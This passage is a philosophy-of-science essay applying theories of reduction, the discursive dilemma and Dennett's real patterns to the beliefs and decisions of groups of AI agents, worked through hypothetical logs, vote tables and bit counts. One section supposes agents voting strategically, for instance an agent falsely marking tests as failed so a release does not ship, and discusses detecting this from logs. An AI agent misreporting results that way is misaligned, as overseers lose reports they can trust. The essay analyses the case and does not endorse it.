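1. The program puts every unopposed post on the board into each newcomer's context.
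2. Given such a context, the model acts on the post about 95% of the time. A reasoner with unlimited time could compute this from the weights, while an actual investigator would estimate it by running the model on a sample of contexts.
3. The group believes a claim if and only if the claim stands unopposed on the board.

It follows that about 95% of the time, newcomers act on what the group believes. The supervisor's version had no exceptions, so the derived statement is a corrected law in Schaffner's sense.

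The two restrictions on added assumptions rule out some shortcuts. An investigator can't assume that newcomers go along with the group, because that is the law to be derived. Nor can the investigator assume that the project has a culture of trust, because the agent-level theory doesn't contain that concept.

On the account Tešić describes, a successful derivation also lets evidence for one theory count as evidence for the other. If newcomers began to ignore the board next week, that would be evidence against both the supervisor's generalisation and the 95% estimate. Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues regard sharing evidence in this way and showing that two theories are consistent as the main aims of reduction. They think a reduction can be worth having even if it explains nothing. The account also allows partial reductions, so the investigator might derive statements about what the group believes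 without having a bridge for what it fears.

### One log and three bridges

The derivation above relies heavily on its third premise, which nothing in the log requires. Suppose one agent posts that the old database is no longer in use (call this claim p), and nobody objects. The private reasoning and notes of four agents show that they believe p, and we can assume the investigator has read them correctly. Eight agents act on p by writing only to the new database. These are the four believers and four others whose notes contain remarks such as "can't confirm this, going with the board". The remaining two agents keep writing to both databases.

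Whether the group believes p depends on the bridge.

| The group believes p if and only if… | What the log shows | Verdict | Verdict if one agent then posts an objection and nothing else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| most members believe p | four of ten believe it | no | no |
| p stands on the board without objection | nobody has objected | yes | no |
| most members use p as a premise for action | eight of ten do so | yes | yes |

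Three investigators could agree on every line of this log, every model weight and every random seed, and still disagree about whether the group believed p.

The choice of bridge also determines which generalisations the investigator can derive, even when the agents and the agent-level theory stay the same. On the majority bridge, the supervisor's generalisation about newcomers doesn't follow, because seven agents might believe something that none of them ever posts, and newcomers cannot see their private reasoning. (Majority bridges also face voting paradoxes, in which the majorities on several connected questions contradict one another.) On the action bridge, the generalisation follows only with an extra assumption, for instance that newcomers can see what the others are doing and copy it.

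### Whether the choice is a stipulation

A reductionist can reply that the log cannot settle this, because the question is about words. "The group believed p" means whatever the writer decides it means, and after that a reader can replace it everywhere with the corresponding statement about agents, as with any shorthand. This resembles an older idea of reduction as translation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Rudolf Carnap, for whom an object is reducible to others if all statements about it can be transformed into statements about the others. Nagel also allows bridges that are conventions, alongside bridges that hold because of what the terms mean and bridges that are factual hypotheses.

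The reply works for a writer who is starting afresh. An incident report could state on its first page that "the group believed" will mean "a claim stood on the board without objection". Replacing the phrase with its definition would then make the report longer without changing what it says.

A definition works less well for a sentence that people were already using. Nagel considers a similar suggestion, that the gas law needs no bridge because physicists now define temperature as mean kinetic energy. He answers that anyone may redefine the word, but they then derive a new sentence that only looks like the gas law. To get the law about temperature in the original sense, they still have to claim that bodies with a certain temperature in the old sense also have it in the new one. That claim could be false, so it still needs evidence.

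The investigator can test the supervisor's sentence in the same way. When the supervisor said that the group believed the old database was out of use, they presumably expected, for example, that newcomers would act on that belief, that an agent answering a customer's question would say the database was out of use, and that someone might correct an agent that wrote to it. Suppose the log contains twenty claims that stood unopposed although most agents privately doubted them. If the agents' answers to customers agreed with the board on eighteen of the twenty, the investigator has a reason to prefer the unopposed-statement bridge. Stipulating that group belief means majority belief would then change what the supervisor's sentence was about, because majority belief doesn't behave as they expected group belief to.

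Nagel argues that if the temperature equation is the only connection between mechanical and thermal terms, nobody can test it, and it works as a convention. But physicists can also connect mechanical terms to viscosity or heat flow, and can then calculate kinetic energy without measuring temperature. The equation is then a hypothesis that could turn out to be false. Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues treat bridge principles as factual claims, and Tešić notes that scientists may therefore differ in how probable they think a given bridge is. Treating the bridge as a factual claim seems to fit the supervisor's case better than stipulating it, provided that group belief has several observable signs.

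A bridge can also make an explanation empty or false. Suppose the incident report states that eight agents abandoned the old database because the group believed it was out of use. On the action bridge, this means that eight agents acted on p because most agents acted on p, which explains nothing. On the majority bridge, it is false, since only four agents believed p. On the unopposed-statement bridge, it means that the eight acted on p because p was on the board and no one had objected. This is informative, and the notes of the four doubters support it. A reductionist can correctly reply that these are three different explanations with the same wording. But the writer then has to find out why the agents acted in order to choose among them, so stipulation alone is not enough.

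Investigators also risk choosing a bridge just to obtain one convenient sentence. Nagel requires evidence for a bridge beyond the law it helps to derive. He writes that physicists would probably have thought little of the kinetic theory if it had yielded only the gas law. It impressed them because it also led to new laws and connected old ones. For instance, they could calculate the number of molecules in a litre of gas from thermal measurements, from the jittering of small particles in a fluid, or from the structure of crystals, and the results agreed. An investigator who used the unopposed-statement bridge to explain the database decision should check whether it also works for other decisions that week.

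Butterfield and Gomes (2020), in *Functionalism as a Species of Reduction*, argue that David Lewis's functionalism, which makes the bridge less arbitrary, improves on Nagel's account. Roughly, a functionalist first describes the role something plays and then looks for whatever plays it. The role of group belief might be to shape what newcomers do and what outsiders hear. If the investigator finds that unopposed posts do both, the bridge follows from the description of the role and that finding.

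This is probably the reductionist's best option, but the investigator has to take group-level talk seriously to find the bridge, because the description of the role comes from what people already expect of group beliefs. The reductionist can fairly respond that they may discard such talk afterwards, since needing a term to discover an explanation does not show that the finished explanation needs it.

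### Groups that hold beliefs in different ways

The best-known objection to Nagel's model is multiple realisability, the idea that one higher-level property can consist in different things in different cases. Hilary Putnam argued in 1967 that creatures with very different nervous systems could all be in pain. Jerry Fodor extended the argument in 1974 to sciences such as economics. People can pay with coins, banknotes or cheques, so no reasonable physical description would fit all payments and nothing else. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* sets out the argument for minds in three premises: mental types are multiply realisable; if they are, they are not identical to physical types; and if they are not identical, psychology does not reduce to physical theory.

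Groups of agents are an easy case for the first premise. One project might settle questions by unopposed posts, another by votes, and a third by whatever is in the planner's file. An unopposed post is then sufficient for group belief but not necessary. Nagel acknowledges that a one-way bridge like this does not generally allow a derivation. Even if newcomers act on every unopposed post, we can't conclude that they act on everything a group believes, because they might ignore what a group decided by vote.

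One response is to list all the realisations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* describes the proposal that a higher-level kind is identical to a disjunction of lower-level ones, even if the list is so long that we could complete it only in principle. Group belief would be "unopposed on the board, or carried by a vote, or in the planner's file", and so on. Jaegwon Kim quotes the objection that a disjunction of basic properties might not be a basic property of the kind that occurs in fundamental laws. If the program copies all three into every newcomer's context, the investigator can replace the list with that shared property and derive the generalisation from it. If the items on the list have nothing in common at the agent level, the investigator has to derive the law separately for each, and has no guarantee that it will hold for the next arrangement someone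 invents.

Another response, which Lewis suggested and Kim developed, is to reduce locally. Pain in general may not be any single neural state, but human pain might be one state, lizard pain another and octopus pain a third. Local reduction suits an investigator with a log of one project, because a bridge that holds for these ten agents and their board is enough to derive what this group did. Variation matters only if the investigator wants to compare incidents across projects, or if the group changes its habits partway through. For example, if the board fails on Wednesday and the agents start deferring to the planner, a bridge that worked on Tuesday will be wrong on Thursday.

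In his 1999 paper, *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, Elliott Sober argues that the variety does not hurt reductionism, even in the general case. Putnam's example was a square peg that does not fit into a round hole. The peg's shape and rigidity seem to explain this better than the positions of its atoms, since a peg made of other atoms would not have fitted either. Sober agrees that the explanation by shape covers more cases. But he holds that the atoms still explain why this peg did not fit, and that the choice between breadth and detail depends on what the person asking wants to know.

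Sober seems right about single events. If the log shows exactly how eight agents came to abandon the old database, that account still explains the decision, even though other projects make such decisions by vote. List and Spiekermann would disagree if the effect would have followed whichever agents had been involved, but that disagreement is about what counts as a cause, which multiple realisability alone does not settle.

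The holist has a better case when the question is about a group that has no log yet. Suppose the supervisor wants to know whether newcomers to next month's project will act on what the group believes, but nobody has decided how the agents on that project will settle questions. The supervisor cannot simulate the new agents without guessing how they will be organised, but can answer from a generalisation that has held under every arrangement so far. An individualist could fairly call this Elster's second best, but a complete log of the current project would not supply the missing data.

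### What remains after a reduction

It is easy to hear "the group's belief was just an unopposed post" as meaning that the group had no belief. Nagel rejects the inference. If scientists find out exactly which bodily conditions produce headaches, he writes, they will have explained headaches, and will not have shown them to be illusory. Temperature similarly survived the reduction of thermodynamics, and people go on measuring it. Tešić makes the same point about light. When physicists identified light waves with electromagnetic waves, they did not discover that light waves were unreal, only that they had been counting one kind of thing as two. (The example of temperature is not beyond dispute. Needham (2010), in *Nagel's analysis of reduction*, denies that the temperature of a gas reduces to mean kinetic energy.)

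Sometimes a new theory has no place for the things the old one described. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning things released, and the demons people blamed for mental illness. Some philosophers put theory replacements on a scale. At one end, the new theory yields a close copy of the old one without any false assumptions. At the other, it yields something like the old theory only if we add assumptions we know are false, and scientists drop the old theory's objects altogether. Philosophers still debate how many replacements count as reductions. Gutschmidt (2014), for instance, asks whether physics contains any eliminative reductions, and examines the relation between thermodynamics and statistical mechanics, among others.

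With the unopposed-statement bridge, the ten-agent case resembles the case of temperature. The derived law about newcomers is close to the supervisor's original, concerns the same thing, and follows from assumptions that are true of the project. A writer may leave the group's belief out of the report but has no reason to call it a fiction. With the majority bridge, the group did not believe p. This result denies that this group had this belief, much as a thermometer might show that a patient has no fever, so it is not elimination either.

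Some group-level statements about agents resemble phlogiston. In one small example, METR at first took "PHASEONE" to name a collective phase, but the fuller transcripts showed no such phase. Other cases lie in between. Suppose a report states that the group decided to delete the old database, and this follows from the log only if we assume that all ten agents had read the proposal. If the log shows that only two had, it would be better to replace the statement with one about those two agents and the eight that went along.

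The comparison with temperature is imperfect because thermodynamics was already a precise science, with instruments and well-tested laws, before anyone reduced it, whereas our knowledge of groups of AI agents is mostly rough generalisations like the supervisor's. Nagel requires the claims of both sciences to be stated explicitly, in terms with fixed meanings, because otherwise we can hardly tell whether a reduction has succeeded. Someone who claims to have derived "the group believed p" should therefore say what that statement meant before the derivation and what observation would have counted against it.

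Nagel also thinks scientists may have good reason to keep using a theory after reducing it. Even if biology were reducible to quantum mechanics, he suggests, the gene theory might remain the better tool for studying heredity. The physics might be too cumbersome, biologists might lack the initial conditions needed to apply it, or they might not find useful analogies in it. A complete log supplies the initial conditions. The other two reasons remain, but they depend on what the people explaining can calculate and what helps them think.

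## Handling groups whose conclusions differ from their members'

A majority bridge attributes a belief to a group when most of its members hold that belief. But some groups reach conclusions that most of their members reject, and philosophers often cite these groups as proof that statements about a group's attitudes are more than shorthand for statements about its members. The argument can be made with only three agents and a few yes-or-no votes, so an investigator can check every step against a log.

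### Three agents and one release

Suppose agents A, B and C must decide whether a release is ready. They all accept that it is ready if and only if the tests pass and the review is done. They have read different files, so they disagree about the tests and the review.

| | Do the tests pass? | Is the review done? | Is the release ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent B | yes | no | no |
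| Agent C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |
| Premise-based rule | yes | yes | yes |
| Conclusion-based rule | unsettled | unsettled | no |

Each agent's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict each other: the tests pass and the review is done, yet the release is not ready. Philip Pettit calls this problem the discursive dilemma. A premise-based rule keeps the majority's answers about the tests and the review and infers that the release is ready, although two of the three agents deny it. A conclusion-based rule keeps the majority's answer that the release is not ready. To be consistent, the group must then also deny that the tests pass or that the review is done, and as Moen notes in *Eliminating Group Agency* (2021), the rule does not determine which.

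Another option is to pick the consistent set of answers that differs from the agents' votes in the fewest places. That doesn't help here. Saying yes to everything differs from the votes in four places, but so do B's answers and so do C's. (Moen expects this rule to side with the premises in an example with the same pattern. By this count, three sets of answers tie there too, so the group would need a tie-breaker.)

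A group can even reach a conclusion that all its members reject. Suppose the release also needs a changelog, which B and C think exists but A thinks is missing. Each of the three requirements now has two votes in favour, so a premise-based rule declares the release ready, although all three agents think it is not. Pettit gives an example with this structure.

A division of labour can also lead a group to a conclusion that none of its members holds, even with only two agents. Moen's *Redundant Group Agency* borrows a case from Franz Dietrich and Christian List in which each subgroup of experts decides one premise for everybody. In a software project, the tester might report that the tests pass while believing that the review is unfinished, and the reviewer might report that the review is done while believing that the tests fail. A script that publishes when both reports are positive would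 then publish a release that neither agent considers ready. Moen calls his example a very special case, but a case like it could easily arise in a project that gives each agent its own check.

### Why group attitudes might be irreducible

A cleverer voting rule would not remove the problem. In 2002, List and Pettit proved that when propositions are logically connected, no rule can meet all four of these conditions:

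- It works for every combination of individual views, as long as each member's views are consistent and complete.
- The group's views are always consistent and complete.
- Every member's views have equal weight.
- The group's view on a proposition depends only on the members' views on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

A group therefore has to give up one of these conditions. It could require more than a simple majority, since a threshold above (k − 1)/k guarantees consistency across k propositions. For three propositions that is more than two-thirds, so all three agents would have to agree, and the group in the example would have no view on the tests, the review or the release. It could instead let A decide everything, but it would then lose whatever B and C know. List and Pettit prefer to give up the last condition, systematicity. A premise-based rule does this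 because it counts votes on the tests and the review but ignores votes on the release.

List and Pettit (2006), in *Group agency and supervenience*, draw a conclusion about how a rational group depends on its members. We might have expected the group's view on the release to be a function of the members' views on the release:

group's view on the release = f(A's view on it, B's view on it, C's view on it)

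The example shows that under a premise-based rule there is no such function. Suppose C changes its mind and now agrees with B that the tests pass and the review is unfinished. The three votes on the release are still yes, no and no. But only A now thinks the review is done, so the group's verdict changes from ready to not ready. A function can't return two different values for the same inputs. What does hold is

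group's views on everything = F(A's views on everything, B's views on everything, C's views on everything)

List and Pettit call the dependence "setwise", not "proposition-wise", which makes it a form of holistic supervenience. The group's verdict on one question cannot change unless something about the members or their rule changes, but that change may concern a different question. The verdict depends on the rule as well as the votes, because the same nine votes give opposite verdicts under the two rules in the table.

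In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit use this result to defend non-redundant realism. Realists hold that some groups are agents with attitudes of their own. Non-redundant realists add that facts about these agents are not readily reducible to facts about the members, so an explanation that leaves the group out loses something. Redundant realists deny this second claim. Eliminativists, including Moen, think that talk of group agents is at most a metaphor and that explanations are better without it.

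The argument that collective-level explanation adds something to complete logs has some initial appeal. If someone knows only that two of three agents opposed the release, its publication looks like a malfunction, but it makes sense once we think of the team as accepting two premises and acting on what follows from them.

### The verdict in one line

An investigator with the log knows more than the votes on the release. If the project uses a premise-based script, the verdict follows from this line:

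ready = (at least two agents say the tests pass) and (at least two agents say the review is done)

The line doesn't mention a group attitude, and it needs only the bridge principle that the team's verdict is whatever the script returns. Holistic supervenience therefore rules out translating "the team thinks the release is ready" as "most members think the release is ready", but it doesn't rule out a longer translation that uses all the votes and the rule. Whether the longer translation counts as a ready reduction depends on who has to carry it out. A person can easily check nine votes by hand, and a program could handle nine thousand.

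The dilemma by itself therefore doesn't establish that groups have minds. Roth (2014), in *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, argues that it must be combined with an argument that group attitudes are indispensable, and distinguishes two kinds. The explanatory argument is that our best theory of some social events cannot do without group attitudes. Roth points out that no such theory has the standing of well-established physics, and that individualist alternatives exist. The practical argument is that participants who want to achieve something together have to keep the group's judgments consistent, whatever theorists say about it.

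AI agents can be in this practical position too. Suppose the release agent has instructions to keep the team's decisions consistent with the team's stated reasons. To do this, it needs the concept of a team decision. But an investigator can explain why the agent overruled B and C by quoting those instructions, without claiming that the team decided anything. Roth's practical argument therefore gives participants a much stronger reason to use group terms than it gives the person reading the log.

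### Members who go along with a conclusion

In the one-line derivation, the group's view on the release comes from votes on other questions. Sylvan goes further in *How to Be a Redundant Realist* and argues that List and Pettit's central inference is invalid. List and Pettit claim that group agents must often believe what few of their members personally believe, and that a group agent's belief in one proposition must often depend on members' attitudes to other propositions. They infer that facts about group agents are not readily reducible to facts about individuals.

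Sylvan objects that "depend" is ambiguous, and that the claim is true only on a reading that has no bearing on reducibility. The ambiguity might matter because what causes a belief can differ from what the belief consists in. A test report may cause B to believe that the tests pass, but B's belief does not consist in the report. Similarly, the votes on the tests might cause the group's belief about the release without being what that belief consists in.

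The group's belief might instead consist in members' attitudes to the release that are weaker than personal belief. Suppose B writes, "I wouldn't ship this, but both boxes are ticked, so I'll treat it as ready", and C writes something similar. All three agents now treat the release as ready, though only A believes it is. If the group's belief consists in the members treating the release as ready, the reduction is simple, because the belief depends on their attitudes to the same proposition the group believes. Sylvan notes that such theories are popular in writing about joint belief, that they explain why groups often believe what few members do, and that List and Pettit never discuss them.

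List and Pettit replied to Sylvan and three other critics in 2012, in the same journal symposium. List's *Group agency and social ontology* summarises their general position as the view that good social science often requires ascribing attitudes to groups, even though group agency has individualistic foundations. A defender of that position could object that Sylvan gets the order of events wrong. B treats the release as ready because the script has already returned "ready", so B's attitude results from the verdict and cannot constitute it.

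An investigator can check in the log whether weaker attitudes account for the verdict. They do not if B's note comes after the script's output, or if the script publishes the release while B and C are still objecting. Sylvan could reply that the script's output becomes a group belief only when the members go along with it. But the log contains both the output and the notes, so the investigator has no reason on either account to add an irreducible group belief.

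List and Pettit also claim that the dependence is so holistic that nobody can predict facts about a group agent from facts about its members. Sylvan considers this claim either false or uncontroversial. In the example, the claim is uncontroversial if the prediction uses only the three votes on the release, but false if it uses all nine votes and the rule, which are enough to predict the verdict.

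### Votes that are not sincere

So far we have assumed that the agents vote for what they believe. Moen challenges this assumption in arguing against group agents. According to Moen, the dilemma arises only if three conditions hold. First, no majority of members answers yes to everything or no to everything. Second, no majority of the members with mixed answers gives the same answers. Third, the members with mixed answers vote sincerely.

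A, B and C meet the conditions about the pattern of their views, but B and C may have a reason to misreport them. Suppose they care mainly about the conclusion and know both the rule and how the others will vote. Under the premise-based rule, sincere votes would publish a release they think is not ready. B can prevent this by also voting no on the tests, and C by also voting no on the review. Under the conclusion-based rule, they get the verdict they want by voting sincerely. Moen then considers members who care mainly about the premises, and arrives at these results:

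| | B and C care most about the premises | B and C care most about the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Premise-based rule | ready; they vote sincerely | not ready; they vote no on everything |
| Conclusion-based rule | ready; they vote yes on everything | not ready; they vote sincerely |

The verdict varies with what the members care about, not with the rule. Moen concludes that the individuals control the outcome, so we have no reason to think the group has a mind that corrects its own inconsistencies.

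One of these results is doubtful. Under the conclusion-based rule, if B cares about the premises, it wants the group to say that the tests pass and the review is unfinished. The group can give those answers with the verdict "not ready", depending on how it breaks the tie. If B voted yes on everything, it would commit the group to a claim about the review that B rejects. So B has no clear reason to misreport, and the rule may matter more than Moen allows when members care about premises. The results for members who care mainly about the conclusion are less doubtful.

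Moen also argues that strategic voting can give a group beliefs that none of its members hold. In his example, three members of a political party all believe that greenhouse gas emissions cause global warming. Two of them oppose a climate policy that the party would have to support if everyone voted sincerely under a premise-based rule. So those two vote against the premises, including the one about global warming, and the party ends up denying something all its members believe. Group-agent realists like List and Pettit count a system as an agent if we predict it best by assuming that its beliefs are mostly true and consistent. We would not predict the party's denial from that assumption, but we can easily explain it by the members' motives.

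However, Moen does not claim that treating a group as an agent never works, and he accepts that explanations at the two levels can complement each other. He also concedes that if members simply preferred to report each of their views truthfully, the group's attitudes would depend on its mechanism for resolving inconsistencies, and we would have to treat the group as an agent to understand it. But an investigator could still derive the verdict from the honest votes and the rule for resolving inconsistencies, and could state that rule without ascribing any belief to the group.

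The concession matters because AI agents may be easier to keep honest than people. List and Pettit hope for a culture in which members approve of one another's sincerity. Moen replies that this would require members to know one another's real views, want approval, and receive it for voting honestly, which is unlikely when most of them gain from a strategic vote. The developer of an AI system has other options, such as asking each agent about the tests before it learns that a release depends on the answer. An agent that doesn't know the rule can't work out which false answer would help. But Moen's examples are about people, and developers would have to test whether a particular model votes strategically and whether it stops when told to.

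The log provides some evidence of whether a vote was strategic. Suppose B votes that the tests fail. The investigator can look up the test results that B received and read B's reasoning. A remark there such as "marking this as failed so it doesn't ship" would be good evidence of a strategic vote. The absence of such a remark would be weaker evidence of a sincere one, since models often leave out what influenced them. It would be more informative if B had told the coder an hour earlier that the tests pass. The investigator could also give a copy of B the same files, with no vote pending, and ask several times whether the tests pass. If it usually says they do, B's vote was probably strategic, although B might have misread a file in the original run.

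If B and C both voted strategically, the sentence "the team concluded that the tests had failed" in an incident report correctly describes the vote. But readers would probably expect the agents to start repairing the tests, and agents who know that the tests pass have no reason to do so. The report should therefore also include what B and C wanted.

### When the rule is only a habit

The derivation also relied on knowing the rule. In some projects it is a few lines of code, but in others the agents discuss the release in a channel until one of them publishes it or they drop the subject. Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, explains why this matters, by reconstructing List and Pettit's argument as follows:

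1. If all the group intentions that people identify are rational, then not all of them follow from the members' attitudes by a rule.
2. All the group intentions that people identify are rational.
3. Therefore, not all of them follow from the members' attitudes by a rule.

Here a group's intention is rational if it fits the group's own beliefs about the reasons for acting. Step 1 rests on the fact that no rule short of dictatorship always makes a group's intentions and beliefs consistent. But Flanagan finds that step 1 also needs the unstated premise that people can identify a group's intention even if no rule determines it.

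Flanagan rejects this premise. We can learn what a person intends by asking, without knowing anything about their neurons. A group cannot speak for itself, and a spokesperson has no inner access to its intentions. We therefore have to identify a group's intention from its members' attitudes, which requires knowing which combinations of attitudes are sufficient for it. So every group intention we can identify follows from the members' attitudes by some rule, and the aggregation results show only that some group intentions are not rational.

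People ascribe a decision to a court by counting the judges' votes on the outcome, even when majorities in the judges' published reasons contradict it. Flanagan cites a 1949 case in which Justice Felix Frankfurter complained that "conflicting minorities in combination bring to pass a result". But we still expect some rationality from groups, so if majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, we hesitate to say that the group intends any of the three.

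If Flanagan is right, anyone who can identify a group's verdict can also derive it, which favours the shorthand reading. But a log may contain many verdicts and no written rule. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, holds that human group behaviour results from combining individual intentions by an explicit or tacit rule, and that we need not assume any collective entity. Agents that settle matters in a channel may well follow a tacit rule, which the investigator has to discover.

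This can be hard even with three agents. Each agent has four consistent sets of answers, so there are 64 possible combinations. The premise-based and conclusion-based rules give different verdicts on the release in only six of them, where one agent says yes to everything and the other two each reject a different premise. A log of thirty releases might not contain any of these six. Even if it contained the votes in the first table and the release went out, the habit might be simply to do what A says. To rule that out, the investigator needs a case in which another agent is the one who says yes to everything.

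With a complete log, the investigator could rerun the discussion for all 64 combinations. But the outcome might also depend on who posts last or how firmly B words its objection. Some groups that notice an inconsistency then vote on which judgment to revise, and Flanagan counts this as another rule. If members instead talk until someone gives way, Moen regards this as bargaining among individuals. The investigator may then find only a tendency, such as the group publishing nine times out of ten when both premises have a majority.

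Even a tendency makes Flanagan's claim look a little too strong. Flanagan thinks behaviour can reveal someone's anger but not, for instance, a decision to offer a particular contract. However, a supervisor who has watched thirty releases may recognise what the team requires and predict the next release without knowing how the agents reach their verdicts. The supervisor would have identified the team's policy from its behaviour, as we often do with people who don't explain themselves.

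The habit may turn out to belong to one agent. For example, the release agent might read the answers about the tests and the review but ignore those about the release. An individualist can easily accept this as an agent-level fact. But B and C might instead drop their objections whenever they see that both premises have a majority. As with the instruction to copy the most common date in the channel, it is unclear whether this is also an agent-level fact.

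List and Spiekermann's position suits this case because it is individualist about what exists and holist about explaining effects that don't depend on which individuals bring them about. Under the premise-based rule, 16 of the 64 combinations of votes lead to publication. The team accepts both premises in all 16, and a list of the votes describes only one of them. If the release would have gone out under any of the 16, the team's acceptance of the premises explains it better than the list does. If it went out only because A was the one who said yes to everything, the explanation should name A.

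## Testing whether a group-level pattern shortens and predicts the log

"The team accepted both premises" covers 16 different combinations of votes in five words. But a short sentence about a group can also be uninformative, so an investigator needs to check whether it captures a regularity in the log. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) offers a test. The paper addresses a dispute among philosophers over whether individual people's beliefs are real or a convenient fiction, but its test works for any description that leaves out detail.

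### Six frames of dots

Dennett printed six frames, A to F, each with ten rows of ninety dots. In every row, runs of ten black dots alternate with runs of ten white ones, so each frame shows five black bars, a pattern he calls bar code. The program that printed the frames also added random errors, or noise. Frame D is almost perfect, frames A and C have 25% noise, and F has so much that nobody could tell it from a random scatter.

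He then asks how many bits it would take to send someone an exact copy of a frame. The least efficient method is the bit map, which gives the colour of every dot in turn and takes 900 bits. Frame D can be described in far fewer bits by stating the bar code rule and listing the few dots that break it. Frame F has so many exceptions that the same method tends to produce a description slightly longer than the bit map. Dennett concludes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, whether or not anyone can think of it.

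Noisy frames need a better method than a plain list of exceptions. Picking out one dot among 900 takes about ten bits. If 25% noise means that a quarter of the dots have the wrong colour, listing frame A's 225 errors would take about 2,250 bits, far more than the bit map. A more efficient code gives common outcomes short codes and rare ones long codes. If a share p of the dots are exceptions, the average cost per dot is

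−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

For p = 0.25 this is about 0.81 bits per dot, or 730 bits for the whole frame. So bar code is a real pattern in frame A, but it saves less than a fifth of the bit map's length.

Different people can also use different patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot. Jones bets on plain bar code and accepts frequent losses. Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise and uses a more complicated rule that is wrong only about 5% of the time. Brown claims to have the more real pattern, but Jones may be making just as much money with less work. For Dennett, both patterns are real, and the choice between them depends on how much money mistakes lose and how much work the calculation takes.

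### A world with a complete log

John Conway's Game of Life is closer to our question because its log is complete. It is a grid of cells, each on or off. At every tick, a cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, the cell will be on. Otherwise it will be off. Anyone who knows which cells are on now can work out the whole future from this rule.

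Players nevertheless talk about larger objects. A glider is an arrangement of five cells that reappears a little further along after four ticks, so it moves even though no cell does. An eater is another arrangement that can destroy a glider in four ticks. Predictions about gliders are quick to make but need a qualification such as "if nothing gets in the way", since stray cells can break a glider up.

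Gliders and eaters in the Game of Life could form a general-purpose computer, which could play chess. William Poundstone estimated that a version able to copy itself would need about 10 trillion cells. An observer who saw only the cells would probably not understand what they were doing. If the observer guessed that they were playing chess, however, he could look for a good move and use it to predict roughly what the cells would do next, without computing each one. The prediction could be wrong if the program played badly.

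This example is good evidence that higher-level descriptions can still be useful when we have a complete log and a known law, but weaker evidence that they are indispensable. The cell-by-cell calculation gives every forecast the chess description does, and it never fails. The chess description saves work, which matters only to someone for whom reading and computing take time or effort.

### What the Martians miss

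Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, had already considered observers who don't need shortcuts to predict behavior. Robert Nozick had suggested to him that very intelligent Martians might predict everything people do from physics alone. On Wall Street they would see particles rather than brokers or bids, yet they would know days ahead which ink marks would appear on the tape that reports the Dow Jones average.

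Suppose the Martians observe a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors. They predict the exact movements of the broker's fingers on the phone and vibrations of the vocal cords. But countless other movements and vibrations, even those of other people, could have replaced the actual ones without affecting what the market did next. Dennett says that Martians who don't see this have missed a real pattern. They have missed that many physically different events are interchangeable, along with the generalisations that cover all of them. Their account doesn't leave out an event or some extra mental ingredient.

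The Martians could respond by calculating what would have happened with each alternative movement, and so learn, case by case, that the market would have done the same thing. To say what the cases have in common, they would still need a description such as "ways of ordering 500 shares". But they might lose nothing without it, since they can already answer every particular question. Dennett thinks they must have the necessary concepts, because beings who observe, theorise and communicate will treat themselves as having beliefs.

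Applied to AI agents, the Martian example suggests that the exact wording of a message may not matter. If the planner had written "Friday it is" instead of "shipping Friday", the coder would probably have done the same work. But an individualist can accept this, because the intention still belongs to one agent, the planner. The example mainly supports describing people by their beliefs instead of their particles. It supports describing the group only where other agents could also have taken the planner's place.

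### Counting bits for 100 agents

To apply the test to a log, an investigator chooses the data, writes a group-level rule, counts the bits for the rule and its exceptions, and then tries the rule on data that played no part in writing it. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, gives the formula for the count:

total length = L(M) + L(D|M)

L(M) is the length of the rule, or model, and L(D|M) is the length of the extra information needed to recover the data once the rule is known.

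Suppose 100 agents work in pairs, with new partners each round, and each agent saves its work every round in one of two file formats, A or B. After 20 rounds there are 2,000 choices, so the bit map takes 2,000 bits. In the first five rounds the choices look irregular, and about half are A. From round 6 on, 95% are A. The supervisor says that the group has settled on A.

The first five rounds cost 500 bits, because the rule doesn't help with them. In the other 15 rounds, each choice costs 0.286 bits on average, by the formula for the dots with p = 0.05. The total is

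500 + 1,500 × 0.286 ≈ 930 bits

plus the rule itself. (A plain list of the 75 exceptions would take about 825 bits instead of 430, because each one costs 11.) The rule would have to be over a thousand bits long to cancel the saving, so the supervisor has found a real pattern in Dennett's sense.

A rule can summarise past choices well and still be useless for predicting later ones, so the investigator also needs to test it on new data, such as the 1,000 choices in rounds 21 to 30. If 95% of these are A again, a code based on the rule needs about 286 bits to describe them. If 95% are B instead, the same code needs about 4,100 bits, four times as many as the bit map.

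### Comparing the group rule with a fair rival

The group-level pattern should be compared with a rule about agents, such as "each agent copies what most of its recent partners chose". Individualists would usually explain events with a rule like this rather than with the bit map's 2,000 digits, so doing better than the bit map is a low standard.

Whether a rule counts as the shortest description depends on which rivals it is compared with, as an example from Gładziejewski shows. He compares three descriptions of the 16-digit string 0110111001101110, counting one bit for each wrong digit and nothing for the instruction to repeat. "Repeat 01 eight times" takes 2 bits plus 10 for errors, "Repeat 01101111 twice" takes 8 bits plus 2 for errors, and copying the string takes 16. The second is the shortest of the three, at 10 bits. But the string is exactly 01101110 written twice, so a rule he did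 not include would need only 8. He also notes that the length of the shortest possible description is not computable. A group-level rule can therefore give a shorter description than every individual-level rule anyone has tried, and someone might still find a better individual-level rule.

Both rules should also be given the same background information. The copying rule depends on who worked with whom, and specifying how 100 agents split into 50 pairs takes about 261 bits for one round. If the copying rule had to include the pairings, it would lose however well it predicted the choices. The log already contains the pairings, so the investigator can give them to both rules and count only the bits needed for the choices. This follows the idea behind Suñé and Martínez's test for real patterns, which is based on conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces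 some data when given other data as input.

The result then depends on details that the supervisor's rule leaves out. The table gives four possibilities, without the length of the rules themselves.

| What else the log shows | Group rule | Individual-level rule | Shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| In rounds 2 to 5, agents mostly copied recent partners | 930 bits | 820 bits | individual |
| From round 6, the same five agents always chose B | 930 bits | 526 bits | individual |
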